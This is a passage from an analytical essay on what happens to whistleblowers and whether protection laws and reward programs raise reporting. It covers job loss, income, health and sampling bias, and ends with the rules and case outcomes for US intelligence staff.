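Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe's *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999) covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 silent observers. Edirisinghe and colleagues report that 69 percent of whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire. Nearly two-thirds said employers in their field had blacklisted them.

In the Down To Earth interview *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, Rothschild put job loss at 69 percent among whistleblowers who reported internally and 84 percent among those who reported externally, so the rate for the whole group may be above 69 percent. She found these people through a support service for whistleblowers whose toll-free number the American magazine *Parade* had printed in the early 1990s. The man who ran the service had received nearly 1,000 calls, and he shared the callers' numbers with her. Everyone she approached agreed to talk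 once they believed she was a university researcher. Refusals therefore did not distort the sample, but it consisted of people who had felt a need for help.

In *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018, mostly Americans reached through advocacy groups. Employers had dismissed 58 of them (63 percent), and 26 had resigned. The survey included only people who had left the role they held when they reported, so the 63 percent figure does not measure the risk of dismissal among all whistleblowers. The survey is more useful for showing what happens to people after they lose their position.

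Many of them struggled to find another job. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, 71 percent said they had been blacklisted. Those who spent time out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average. The average across all respondents was about two years, which implies that a little over half were unemployed at some point. Martin Woods, whose disclosures led to a major American money-laundering case against the bank Wachovia, got a job offer from a British private bank. According to Truthout's *We Need to Protect the Whistleblowers Who Save Our Skins*, the British bank withdrew the offer when it learned that he was a whistleblower, and then won the court case he brought.

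Re-employment is the main legal remedy for unfair dismissal in many countries, but *Retaliation for Whistleblowing* describes very little research on how whistleblowers fare when they return.

A Dutch study, *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018), matched each of 27 whistleblowers with five members of a national survey panel who had not reported wrongdoing and were of the same sex, age group, education and type of household. About 63 percent of the whistleblowers had a paid job, compared with 76 percent of the matched group. With so few whistleblowers, that gap could be due to chance. About half of them had reported at least four years earlier, so some who had lost a job had probably found another. Even so, 81 percent of the whistleblowers said that reporting had been very bad for their work, and 82 percent said the same of their income.

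### Income and legal costs

In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, 60 of the 92 people stated their earnings before and after they reported wrongdoing. Forty earned less afterward, nine earned the same and eleven earned more. Since the other 32 did not answer, the share of the whole sample with lower earnings could be from 43 to 78 percent.

Kenny and colleagues also report an average fall in earnings of 67 percent, but this cannot be the average for all 60 people. Even if 40 had lost everything, the 20 who lost nothing would have kept the average below 67 percent. The figure may be the average for only the 40, or it may be their share of the 60, reported by mistake. The finding that two-thirds lost income is reliable enough to use in an estimate, but the size of the loss is not.

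Of the 40 people who estimated their legal costs, 17 had spent £10,000 or less, 13 had spent between £10,000 and £100,000, and ten had spent more, including two who had spent over £1 million. Fewer than half of the people who answered a question about help with fees had received any. Those who retrained paid about £16,000 on average, and half of those who described their pensions had lost some of their entitlement. Of the 61 people who estimated the time they had spent on their case, 24 had spent more than 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

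The average total cost, including lost earnings, was £216,987, but 58 percent of the sample did not report costs above £100,000, so the average is a poor guide to what one person should expect. People who lost income seem to have borne nearly all of the total. Their average was £483,654, and if they were the same 40 people, they account for about £19.3 million of the £20 million total. These sums cover the time since each person's report, which ranged from six months to ten years, and leave out future earnings.

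### Health

Van der Velden and colleagues used a standard questionnaire to measure mental health over the previous month and counted a score as severe if it fell in roughly the worst fifth of everyone they compared.

| Group | Severe mental health problems |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers (27) | 44.4% |
| People with work disabilities (194) | 34.0% |
| Cancer patients (130) | 23.8% |
| Matched group (135) | 7.4% |

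The odds of severe problems were about ten times as high among the whistleblowers as in the matched group. The paper lists 19 affected people in the matched group, but its percentage and odds both fit 10. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, the whistleblowers were clearly worse off than people with work disabilities, but there was no clear difference between them and cancer patients. The 44.4 percent rate among whistleblowers represents only 12 people, and with sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 28 and 63 percent.

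About 85 percent of the whistleblowers in the study had severe symptoms on at least one of five further scales, which covered anxiety, depression, distrust, fear of public places and poor sleep. In the general population, 20 percent reach that level on each scale, but a larger share reach it on at least one of the five. If the scales were unrelated, that share would be 67 percent. The fair comparison for the 85 percent is lower than that, because someone with anxiety often sleeps badly too, but it is still well above 20 percent.

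Rothschild and Miethe's results, as cited by Van der Velden and colleagues, look similar, at 84 percent for severe depression or anxiety, 69 percent for declining physical health and 53 percent for trouble in family relations. The agreement confirms less than it seems to, because both samples came from organizations that help whistleblowers.

Neither study measured people's health before they reported. Van der Velden and colleagues reasonably think it highly unlikely that more than 80 percent already had such problems, but a smaller number may have. The problems seem to last, since people who had reported before 2012 were no healthier than those who had reported since. But each group had only about 13 people, so only a very large difference would have shown.

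In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, 66 percent of whistleblowers described their mental health as worse than before they reported, and 24 percent described it as better. When asked about personal benefits, 71 percent named peace of mind.

### Correcting for who is in the sample

Suppose colleagues identify 1,000 employees as the sources of serious reports, and 300 of them lose their jobs. If half of those 300 and a tenth of the other 700 call a support line, it will have 220 callers, of whom 150, or 68 percent, have lost their jobs. A survey of the callers would give a rate within one percentage point of Rothschild and Miethe's figure, but more than double the true rate of 30 percent.

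Now suppose a researcher surveys the current staff instead, and 20 of the 300 have returned to work for the same employer. The survey can reach 720 of the 1,000 people, of whom only 20, or 3 percent, have lost a job. The Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey implies a similar dismissal rate. In that survey, 36 percent of identified reporters met a reprisal or threat, and 8.9 percent of those were dismissed, or about 3 percent of all identified reporters.

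The example uses invented inputs. The real samples also came from different workforces, and federal employees are harder to dismiss than most American workers. But the example shows how a true rate of 30 percent could appear as 68 percent in one survey and 3 percent in another.

The same reasoning can run backwards. The odds of harm among callers equal the true odds multiplied by how many times likelier harmed people are to call. Dividing by a guess at that number gives an estimate of the true rate:

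| Harmed people likelier to seek help by a factor of | True rate of job loss, if 69% in the sample | True rate of severe mental health problems, if 44% in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 21% |
| 5 | 31% | 14% |
| 10 | 18% | 7% |

Nobody has measured the factor. If it were ten, it would explain the entire difference between the Dutch whistleblowers and their matched group. A factor that large seems unlikely for mental health, since people approach these bodies mainly for advice on their cases, but a factor of three is quite plausible.

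Kenny and colleagues argue that their sample has the opposite bias. People with contacts in advocacy groups may have more support than other whistleblowers, so average costs could be higher than the survey shows. This may be true among people who lose their positions, but it is much less likely among everyone who reports wrongdoing, since most of them never need such a group.

### What protects people

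The evidence is strongest for allies at work, though all of it comes from whistleblowers' own accounts. The military base study, *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, linked retaliation to a lack of support and to a worse relationship with the supervisor, so a whistleblower can lose an ally when she needs one.

Support from outside the organization has mixed results. Edirisinghe and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues (2020) in which help from government agencies and campaign groups made no significant difference to bullying by coworkers. Outside groups have little influence over how coworkers treat each other, but they may be able to help with a lawsuit. Kenny and colleagues' interviewees who obtained legal help thought it had greatly improved their chances. Lawyers prefer strong cases, however, so some of these people might have done well anyway.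 *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing*, by Kenny and Fotaki, concludes that whistleblowers depend on institutional support to get through the aftermath, and on personal networks when that support is missing.

The effect of vindication is the least studied. Edirisinghe and colleagues mention a whistleblower who got a job back after regulators ruled on the case, but van der Velden and colleagues did not examine whether people whose reports succeeded were healthier. Many disputes end without a clear verdict. Some people Kenny and colleagues interviewed had settled because they could not afford to continue, and were disappointed to receive neither an admission nor an apology.

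Savings help people hold out longer. Only three of the 58 interviewees had no trouble with the costs, and two of those were of retirement age and comfortably off. A new career may help too. Survey respondents who had made a positive career change were over five times as likely to report better mental health, although people who are recovering well are also better able to find work.

None of these studies shows how much any protection lowers the risk, so they justify choosing a lower figure within a range but not applying a multiplier.

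### Low, middle and high estimates

The figures below apply to reporters whom others in the organization have identified.

| Outcome | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the job | 3% | 30% (18–43%) | 69% |
| Earns less than before, years later | 2% | 20% (12–29%) | 67% |
| Has severe mental health problems | 7% | 14% (7–21%) | 44% |

The low figure for job loss comes from the board's 2010 survey. The low figure for mental health is the rate in the Dutch matched group, so it assumes that reporting does no lasting harm. The high figures are the uncorrected results of Rothschild and Miethe for jobs, Kenny and colleagues for income, and van der Velden and colleagues for mental health. The middle figures for jobs and mental health correct the high ones by assuming that harmed people were three to ten times as likely to seek help as unharmed people, with five as the central guess.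 The low and middle figures for income assume that two-thirds of people who lose their jobs end up earning less, as in the survey by Kenny and colleagues. These income figures leave out people who keep their jobs but miss a promotion, about 14 percent of identified reporters in the 2010 survey.

For someone who has not yet reported, the middle column is the best starting point. A federal employee with a manager's written support belongs nearer the low column. The high column describes people whose disputes have already led them to seek help, so it suits an employee who has been dismissed and is looking for a lawyer. That employee may also want to plan for about two years without work and legal costs that may well exceed £10,000.

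An insider who may never be identified has a lower risk of losing their job. If the chance of being identified is 43 percent, the federal average, the middle figure of 30 percent falls to about 13 percent.

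## Judging whether legal protection and rewards raise reporting

Legislators use laws to try to change how often people report wrongdoing and how often they face retaliation. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, about 40 federal laws protect the public and whistleblowers. Most US states also protect public employees who report their employer. Such a law can lead more observers to report, lead fewer managers to punish them, or compensate people whom managers have already punished, and it may do one of these without the others. For example, a law that paid every victim generously would not raise reporting if employees had never heard of it, and a law that made managers careful could reduce retaliation even if no employee ever won a case. Judging a law therefore requires separate evidence for each effect.

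### Federal reporting after the statutes

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 banned reprisals against federal employees for disclosures and allowed sanctions against officials who retaliated. The Merit Systems Protection Board's surveys began in 1980, so no comparable reporting rate exists from before the law. The early surveys can show only whether more employees reported as the law became established, and the rate stayed at about 30 percent from 1980 to 1983. The board found no evidence that the protections had improved employees' expectations or experiences of reprisal. It added that a questionnaire could not properly show how well the law had served individuals with a case.

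Congress responded with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The act lowered employees' burden of proof, made the Special Counsel independent of the Merit Systems Protection Board, and let employees take a reprisal claim to the board themselves if the Special Counsel did not obtain relief. By 1992 the reporting rate had risen from 30 to 50 percent, though the survey used a new question, which may account for part of the rise.

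In 1992 the Merit Systems Protection Board found that 59 percent of silent observers thought nothing would be done and 33 percent thought reporting was too risky, almost the same shares as in 1983. If the new act had worked mainly by calming fear, fear should have become a less common reason for silence relative to the belief that nothing would be done. The figures fit a change that reduced every kind of silence equally, such as the new question or the agencies' programs for involving staff.

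*Can Laws Protect Whistle-Blowers?* (Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan, 1999) treated changes in federal law as a natural field experiment and compared the 1980, 1983 and 1992 surveys. Reporting had risen by 1992, but retaliation against identified reporters had also risen, from 20 to 37 percent by the board's figures. The legal changes may have increased reporting, but they did not prevent the rise in retaliation.

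The surveys cannot show that the law caused either change, because Congress protected all these employees at once and the surveys included no unaffected group. The board left the Postal Service, the FBI and the Tennessee Valley Authority out of its 1992 sample because the relevant part of the U.S. Code did not cover most of their staff. A matching survey of postal workers could have shown whether reporting also rose where the law had not changed.

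In *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* (1993), Near, Dworkin and Miceli reviewed studies of federal employees, of states with and without whistleblower statutes, and of people whose job was to report. They concluded that legal sanctions had been "singularly unsuccessful" in encouraging whistleblowing. The comparison between states is not conclusive, because states that pass such laws may differ in other ways from states that do not.

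One reason for a weak effect is that many employees knew little about the law. In 1992, three years after the new act, GAO found that 83 percent of federal employees were at least somewhat aware that a protective law existed, but 73 percent knew little or nothing about how it protected them. Only 13 percent thought the protection adequate, while 36 percent thought it inadequate and 43 percent had no basis to judge. GAO also reviewed 19 agencies and found that only two had informed all their employees of their rights.

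### What complainants win

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, bans companies listed in the United States from punishing employees who report fraud. Its test looks generous to employees because employers carry the same heavy burden of proof as federal agencies. OSHA investigates complaints, and either side can appeal to an administrative law judge in the Department of Labor.

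Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, examined every decision from roughly the first three years, more than 700 in all, and coded the reasons given. OSHA decided 361 cases and found for the employee in 13 of them, or 3.6 percent. Judges decided 93 and found for the employee in six. OSHA's later statistics, added up over six fiscal years, allow a comparison:

| Outcome at OSHA | Complaints filed 2002–2005 | Determinations, fiscal 2018–2023 |
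|---|---|---|
| Decided for the employee | 13 (2.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 57 (11.6%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissed | 348 (70.9%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawn or taken elsewhere | 73 (14.9%) | 172 (21.4%) |
| Total | 491 | 803 |

Most employees lost before anyone considered whether they had been punished for reporting. Two-thirds of OSHA's rulings for employers, and 95 percent of the judges' rulings for them, rested on a procedural rule or the limits of the statute. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline. Others worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, or had reported fraud in general instead of fraud against shareholders. When OSHA considered causation, it sided with the employee in 10.7 percent of cases. When judges considered it, they sided with the employee in 55.6 percent, but this was only a handful of cases. Moberly concluded that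 OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof.

Congress removed some of these obstacles in 2010 by extending the deadline to 180 days and covering subsidiaries, but rulings for employees stayed rare. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted 21 complaints with merit and 1,211 dismissals from 2002 to May 2011. In the later period in the table, OSHA upheld nine complaints and dismissed 466, so employees won about 2 percent of decided cases.

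Outcomes look better for employees when settlements are counted. Employees won or settled in 14 percent of the early complaints and 21 percent of the later determinations. The rate is similar under the other whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces. GAO reported that 21 percent of complaints closed in fiscal 2007 ended in the complainant's favor, nearly all through settlements, but that the true figure might be nearer 19 percent. About one in five complainants can therefore expect to get something. Moberly asked for the settlement amounts but did not receive them. Some may be small, since a company may settle just to avoid a hearing or bad publicity.

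Federal employees have a separate route through the Office of Special Counsel. Its *OSC's 2024 Accomplishments Include Record-Breaking Results and First-Ever Actions* (2025) reports 450 favorable actions for federal complainants in fiscal 2024, the most in the agency's history. In 2010, about 1 percent of the federal workforce perceived a reprisal or threat after telling someone about wrongdoing. In a workforce of about two million, that would be about 20,000 people a year. Not all 450 actions concerned whistleblowers, but even if they had, they would have reached about one in 45 of those people.

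A law can reduce retaliation even if employees win few cases under it. If managers stopped the most blatant punishments because they feared a lawsuit, the remaining cases would be weaker and employees would lose a larger share of them. Moberly warns against inferring from his data whether the act changed the amount of whistleblowing or retaliation. Win rates are also low in other employment cases. In his comparison, employees won 6.0 percent of race discrimination charges decided by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and 13.0 percent of employment cases in federal court.

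### Why a remedy may not persuade a frightened observer

Suppose an accountant expects to lose her job if she reports false invoices. A legal remedy could persuade her to report by reducing what she expects to lose. If she has a 20 percent chance of a settlement that would make good half of her loss, the law reduces her expected loss by only a tenth. In their study of unemployment benefits, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos estimated that ending job losses altogether would raise safety complaints by 36.9 percent. If a tenth of the protection has a tenth of the effect, complaints would rise by about 4 percent. The federal rate of reporting to outside bodies would then rise from 1.8–6.2 percent to about 1.9–6.4 percent, too small a change for any survey to detect.

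That calculation overstates the law's value to her in some respects. It assumes that she would file a complaint, although most federal employees who perceived a reprisal in 2010 did not go to the Special Counsel or the board. It ignores the months or years she would have to pay rent before any money arrived. A remedy also does nothing about coworkers who stop speaking to her or her belief that managers would ignore the invoices.

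Employees may overestimate how well the law protects them. Among federal employees surveyed in 1992, 66 percent called adequate legal protection against retaliation a very important encouragement to report. An employee who doesn't know how often whistleblowers win retaliation cases might feel safer than she is and report. The law would then raise reporting without protecting anyone, and the effect might fade as colleagues saw what happened to her.

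### Laws that change what employers do

Defenders of these statutes can reply that the law can encourage employees to report wrongdoing even if only their employers know about it. A company that fears lawsuits may train its managers, open a hotline and have a lawyer review any dismissal of someone who has complained. Employees would then respond to those changes, regardless of how many whistleblowers win in court.

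Some evidence supports this reply. Near, Dworkin and Miceli found that organizations' own procedures worked better than legal ones for both whistleblowers and organizations. The Merit Systems Protection Board reports that employees are more likely to tell managers about a problem when they believe managers want to hear about it and will act. In describing a 2012 study by Miceli, Near and colleagues, The Psychologist notes that organizations often concentrate on protecting people after they report and could do more to encourage them to report in the first place.

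This evidence shows that employers' conduct matters, but not that statutes change it. In the federal surveys, about 15 percent of all reporters faced reprisals or threats in both 1980 and 2010, despite major laws passed in 1978 and 1989. A company can also respond to a law by improving its paperwork instead of ending retaliation. For example, a manager may learn to document a critic's lateness before dismissing them.

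Some laws regulate employers directly. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires organizations with 50 or more workers to run internal reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It also lets employees report straight to a public authority, and employers who punish a whistleblower must prove that they did so for another reason.

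The directive's effect on behavior is still largely unknown. Most member states missed the December 2021 deadline to write it into national law, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them, including Germany, to pay penalties for the delay. Because employees in some countries gained protection months or years before employees in others, researchers could compare countries to estimate the effect. They would need surveys that asked people who had seen wrongdoing the same question in several countries before and after each change. A rise in logged reports would not show that more people were speaking up, because a company that opens its first hotline will record more reports even if employees had been telling their supervisors just as often.

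Enforcement can also weaken after a law has passed. A fiscal 2027 proposal described by JD Supra would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about 67 percent of the current number, to handle complaints under the workplace safety act.

### Protection and unfounded reports

Critics of whistleblower laws worry that an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could gain protection by making an accusation, because her dismissal would then look like retaliation. In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider built a model of this problem and tested it in a laboratory experiment. They compared "belief-based" protection, which is easy to obtain, with stricter "fact-based" protection.

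Belief-based protection led to more reports, both truthful and fraudulent. The fraudulent ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prosecutor receives ten true reports and two false ones without protection, so 83 percent of investigations would find something. With protection, she receives 20 true reports and 15 false ones, and the share falls to 57 percent. If she investigates only when the chance of success is above 60 percent, she stops investigating, and managers have less to fear than they did without protection, even though twice as many honest employees come forward.

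Fact-based protection reduced these problems in the experiment. Outside the laboratory, insiders seldom know all the facts, so a law that protected only those who turned out to be right would give people who already worry about proof another reason to keep quiet. The federal test, which requires a reasonable belief, lies between the two.

It is unclear how common dishonest reports are in real workplaces. Laboratory participants lose little by lying, but an employee who invents a fraud can ruin her reputation. In the survey of chief internal auditors at American manufacturers, investigators upheld 65 percent of whistleblowers' complaints. Some of the others may have been honest mistakes.

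### Rewards for information

Unlike legal protections, reward programs pay people who report wrongdoing. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Since 2010, the SEC has paid 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects to people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

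Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 38 percent of them in sectors where they had a realistic chance of a reward under the False Claims Act, such as health care, and about 18 percent elsewhere. If the additional frauds exposed by rewarded employees would otherwise have stayed hidden, employees in those sectors exposed about 2.8 times as many frauds as they would have without rewards. If a journalist or regulator would have exposed those additional frauds later, the factor is about 2.1.

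Both figures depend on the sectors being otherwise alike, which they are not. A hospital billing clerk can see a false claim on her screen, while few employees of a manufacturer see how it values its inventory. Regulators also watch health care closely. The sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show what share of employees who knew of a fraud reported it.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) addresses part of this problem by using appeals-court decisions that changed the financial incentive to file False Claims Act lawsuits in some parts of the country. Where the incentive grew, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, government investigations lasted longer, the government joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in settlements. If money had mostly attracted opportunists, the government should have joined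 a smaller share.

The contrast with the laboratory experiment probably arises because the two kinds of law treat bad claims differently. An employee can gain belief-based protection simply by reporting, but she collects a reward only if the government recovers money. A weak claim therefore earns her no reward and may bring her years of trouble.

Rewards offer most reporters little compensation. In fiscal 2023, the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and paid awards to 68 people, which implies a 0.4 percent chance of payment. The chance may be closer to 1 percent, because awards follow tips by several years and there were fewer tips in the past. At 1 percent, a $1 million award has an expected value of about $10,000. Former employees surveyed by Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell reported average costs of about £217,000. Reporting for a reward makes financial sense mainly for someone who has strong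 documentary evidence of a large fraud or has already lost her job.

One advantage of a False Claims Act lawsuit for a frightened employee is that she files it under seal, so the company does not learn of it from the court while the government investigates. The seal can last for years, but her name usually comes out at the end, and her employer may guess it much sooner.

### Payment and conscience

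A reward could also deter people who would have reported out of duty, for instance because they fear colleagues will assume they did it for the money. In the 1992 federal survey, only 10 percent of employees said that being eligible for a cash award was very important in encouraging them to report. But people may not like to admit that money would sway them, and the awards open to most federal employees were small.

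In Feldman and Lobel's experimental surveys for *The incentives matrix*, rewards mattered most when people were not greatly troubled by the wrongdoing, and added little or even discouraged reporting when they were. This suggests offering rewards for reporting complicated billing frauds, which upset few people, but not for reporting dangers to children, which upset nearly everyone.

Experiments with real payments have been more favorable to rewards than studies of imagined cases. When participants could report a simulated fraud that harmed others, a reward raised reporting, and the prospect of public judgment did little to reduce the increase. The sums were small, however, and nobody's career was at stake. Careers were at stake in the False Claims Act cases, and the results show that any loss of conscientious reporters was smaller than the gain in other reporters. Crowding out is therefore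 a reason to expect rewards to raise reporting of very grave wrongs by less, but not to reduce it.

### What a new statute can be expected to do

The expected effect depends mainly on what the statute provides:

| Provision | Reporting | Retaliation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to complain after a reprisal | Odds × 1.0 to 1.05 | No measured fall | About one complainant in five gets something |
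| Employers must run channels, and an agency checks that they do | Odds × 1.0 to 1.5, for internal reports | Unknown | None by itself |
| Share of money recovered | Odds × 1.0 to 2.8, for reports of fraud to the paying agency | No measured fall | Large sums for very few people |

The 1.5 multiplier for channels is the same ceiling used for employees who expect action and little punishment. Channels raise reporting by changing those expectations, so an estimator should not apply both adjustments. The 2.8 multiplier is also a ceiling, and it comes from a comparison of sectors that differed in other ways. At most, it would raise the rate of reporting to outside bodies from 1.8–6.2 percent to about 5–16 percent. It applies only if there is money to recover, so the multiplier is 1.0 for a safety hazard that has cost nobody any money.

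The federal starting rate comes from a workforce that had been protected by statute for three decades, so a similar state law for hospitals is no reason to raise that rate. At best, the law removes a reason to lower it. Estimates for the first year or two should be more cautious than those for later years, because few employees will know about the law and none will have seen a colleague use it.

Before giving a new statute any weight, an estimator should check whom it covers (staff on classified work often come under separate rules), how soon after a reprisal an employee must complain, and whether the enforcing agency has the staff to investigate. Once complaints begin to close, the share that end in a decision or settlement for the employee, and the time each one took, will be better evidence than the wording of the act.

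## Adjusting for secrecy and missing channels

Most people who report wrongdoing start inside the organization, usually with a boss, and according to Near, four in five of them never go further. The starting rates therefore apply to observers who have someone inside to tell.

People report to their bosses even when the law doesn't protect them for doing so. Until a 2016 act, FBI employees who reported to an ordinary supervisor had no protection, because the rules covered only reports to certain designated officials. GAO examined 38 retaliation complaints that Justice Department investigators closed between 2009 and 2013. The investigators had rejected 19 at least partly because the employee told the wrong person, and in at least 14 of those the employee had told one of their own managers. After Congress protected reports up the chain of command, that reason accounted for about 4 percent of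 closed complaints.

### When nobody inside can take a report

A workplace without a hotline, inspector general or compliance office may still have managers who took no part in the wrongdoing. The lack of a formal office matters less than it may seem, since only 5.1 percent of federal employees who observed wrongdoing went to their inspector general. Comparisons of workplaces with and without a formal channel are weak evidence of a larger effect. A 1993 paper by Barnett, Cochran and Taylor, based on a survey of nearly 300 human resources executives, linked formal disclosure procedures to more internal reports. But executives can count only the reports that reach them, and a new procedure directs more reports their way. In a 2007 experiment by Kaplan and Schultz, people who read about a company with an anonymous channel were less willing to use its ordinary, named ones, so some hotline reports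 would have been made anyway. Oelrich's result for compliance measures does not isolate the effect of a channel either.

The situation is much worse if the only people who could receive a report are responsible for the wrongdoing. Nobody seems to have measured what observers do then, but the federal figures set some limits. About 52 percent of observers told someone able to act. If all of them reported externally instead, the external rate would be 52 percent, and if none did, it would stay at 1.8 to 6.2 percent. By Near's figure, about a fifth of those who report internally later report externally, which would put the rate at about 10 percent. This could be too low, because some of the others stopped only when managers fixed the problem. It could also be too high, because observers with no inside recipient would have to report externally without first seeing an internal report fail. For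 an ordinary workplace, 10 percent is a reasonable upper figure.

Federal employees' distrust of Congress and the news media does not fully explain which outside bodies they tell about wrongdoing. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey, three times as many employees trusted GAO with their name as trusted the media, yet the same share of observers, 0.6 percent, reported to each. GAO is remote from most employees, and people probably report to someone they already know how to reach.

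### What secrecy does to each link

In a secrecy-bound program, law or contract forbids staff to disclose the work's existence or content. This affects every step from seeing wrongdoing to being punished for reporting it.

Secret programs usually divide staff into compartments and give each person only the information their task requires. Suppose a program has 1,000 staff, and each one who sees some wrongdoing has a 1 percent chance of reporting it outside, independently of the others. If all 1,000 see it, a report is practically certain. If 50 see it, the chance is 39 percent, and if ten do, it is 10 percent. Multiplying the reporting rate by total staff therefore gives far too high an estimate when only a few of them see the wrongdoing.

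Compartments also make wrongdoing harder to recognize. An engineer who sees one alarming test result may assume that someone with fuller access has approved it, and she cannot ask a friend in another team or look for published criticism. Cover stories also hide wrongdoing, since staff who believe they are making vaccines have no reason to report a weapons program. Those who suspect something will have more doubts about proof than the average federal observer, so the strongest adjustment for doubt (0.73 times the odds) is a sensible default.

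Secrecy law raises the possible penalty for reporting from losing a job to going to prison. An American official who gives classified information to a newspaper can face charges under the Espionage Act of 1917. The same official may lawfully take it to an inspector general or, by the proper procedure, to the intelligence committees of Congress, but staff may not know this. Wagner (2026), in *Watchdog*, reported that the non-disclosure agreements at the National Security Agency (NSA) did not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency routinely failed to educate its workers about their rights. An employee who has signed an agreement to keep everything secret may think any report is a crime.

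People who can lawfully receive a disclosure also need clearance, and sometimes specific approval to learn that a program exists. An inspector without that access cannot check an insider's claims. Many of the outside bodies that federal employees trust have no role in these cases. For example, GAO notes that the Office of Special Counsel has no authority to receive complaints from intelligence staff.

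Finally, a small cleared staff makes the source easy to find. A secret program keeps a list of everyone with access and often a log of who opened which file, so the chance of identification for a serious disclosure is closer to 80 to 100 percent than to the federal average of 43 percent. Managers can then suspend the source's clearance, which ends the job without a dismissal and bars the source from similar work elsewhere. All FBI employees need a clearance, and clearance decisions fall under different legal rules from other personnel actions. GAO found only four FBI complaints between 2018 and 2023 that alleged a retaliatory clearance decision. Such retaliation may be rare, or employees may not have known that they could ask the Justice Department's inspector general to review these decisions, since the bureau's mandatory training did not mention it.

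### Rules and outcomes for intelligence staff

US intelligence staff gained whistleblower protection late and in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019), the first law written for them, in 1998, set out how to make a complaint but gave no specific protection to those who made one. In 2012 President Obama issued a directive, PPD-19, that banned retaliation through personnel or security clearance decisions. An employee who loses before an agency's inspector general can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. Congress later wrote much of this into law, and in early 2018 it extended protection against reprisal to intelligence contractors.

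Intelligence staff do use inspectors general. The six offices that GAO reviewed received 5,794 complaints in fiscal 2017 and 2018. The government does not publish how many people those agencies employ, but if they employ around 100,000, the rate is about three complaints per 100 employees a year, close to the company average that Odri and colleagues cite. Some complaints came from contractors or the public, and many probably concerned ordinary matters such as false timesheets. Still, the rate is a reason not to assume that secrecy stops people from reporting when someone is cleared to receive their complaints. The offices opened investigations into about one complaint in six. Closed investigations had taken between 113 and 410 days on average, depending on the agency, and the 87 still open in 2019 had lasted 589 days on average.

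Complaints of retaliation seldom succeed. The Daily Beast's *US intelligence shut downs damning report on whistleblower retaliation* describes unclassified memos from an inspection of the same six agencies. Between 2010 and 2016, their inspectors general received 190 allegations of reprisal, investigated 61 and found 57 unsubstantiated. They upheld one, after 742 days. The acting head of the office running the inspection halted it before a final report was produced, after learning that one of the inspectors was suing the CIA for retaliation. That inspector had a personal stake in the findings, but the counts came from the agencies' own records, and a former deputy head of the office broadly confirmed the findings.

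One success in 190 is 0.5 percent, lower than the roughly 2 percent of decided cases that employees win under Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of the 190 cases may have been weak, but the inspectors also found no clear standard for investigating them. In the first case to reach an outside panel, an employee accused the NSA's inspector general of retaliating against him for reporting wasteful spending. The Defense Department's inspector general rejected the claim, but the panel reversed that decision.

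FBI employees who persist do somewhat better. Of 50 retaliation complaints that the Justice Department's adjudicating and appeals offices closed from 2018 to 2022, 24 failed a threshold rule, eight ended in settlements and four in orders for corrective action. At most 24 percent of the complainants obtained some relief, about the same share as under the laws that OSHA enforces. One case took about six and a half years.

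A recent case shows how classification can delay even a lawful complaint. In May 2025 an intelligence employee accused the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, of restricting a secret report for political reasons. The employee chose to take the complaint to Congress, but doing so required security guidance from Gabbard's office. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reported that the inspector general had asked for the guidance at least monthly since June, and that Gabbard's general counsel cited "complexity in the classification". CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) dates her final approval to January 30, 2026, more than eight months after the complaint, and mentions a government shutdown and staff changes.

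The general counsel then warned the employee's lawyer that either of them could face criminal charges for revealing classified material in a briefing to lawmakers, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). Two inspectors general thought the main allegation was not credible, so the delay may have hidden nothing important, but an official accused of something worse would have had the same control over when Congress learned of it.

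Insiders at the NSA who went to the press also say they tried other routes first. Thomas Drake, a senior official, complained to his superiors, to inspectors general and to congressional staff before he spoke to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010 and dropped the charges the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists a large archive of secret files in 2013, says he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA says it found only one relevant email, in which he asked a legal question. PPD-19 did not cover contractors, so he would have had little protection for raising concerns internally.

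### Contractors at nuclear sites

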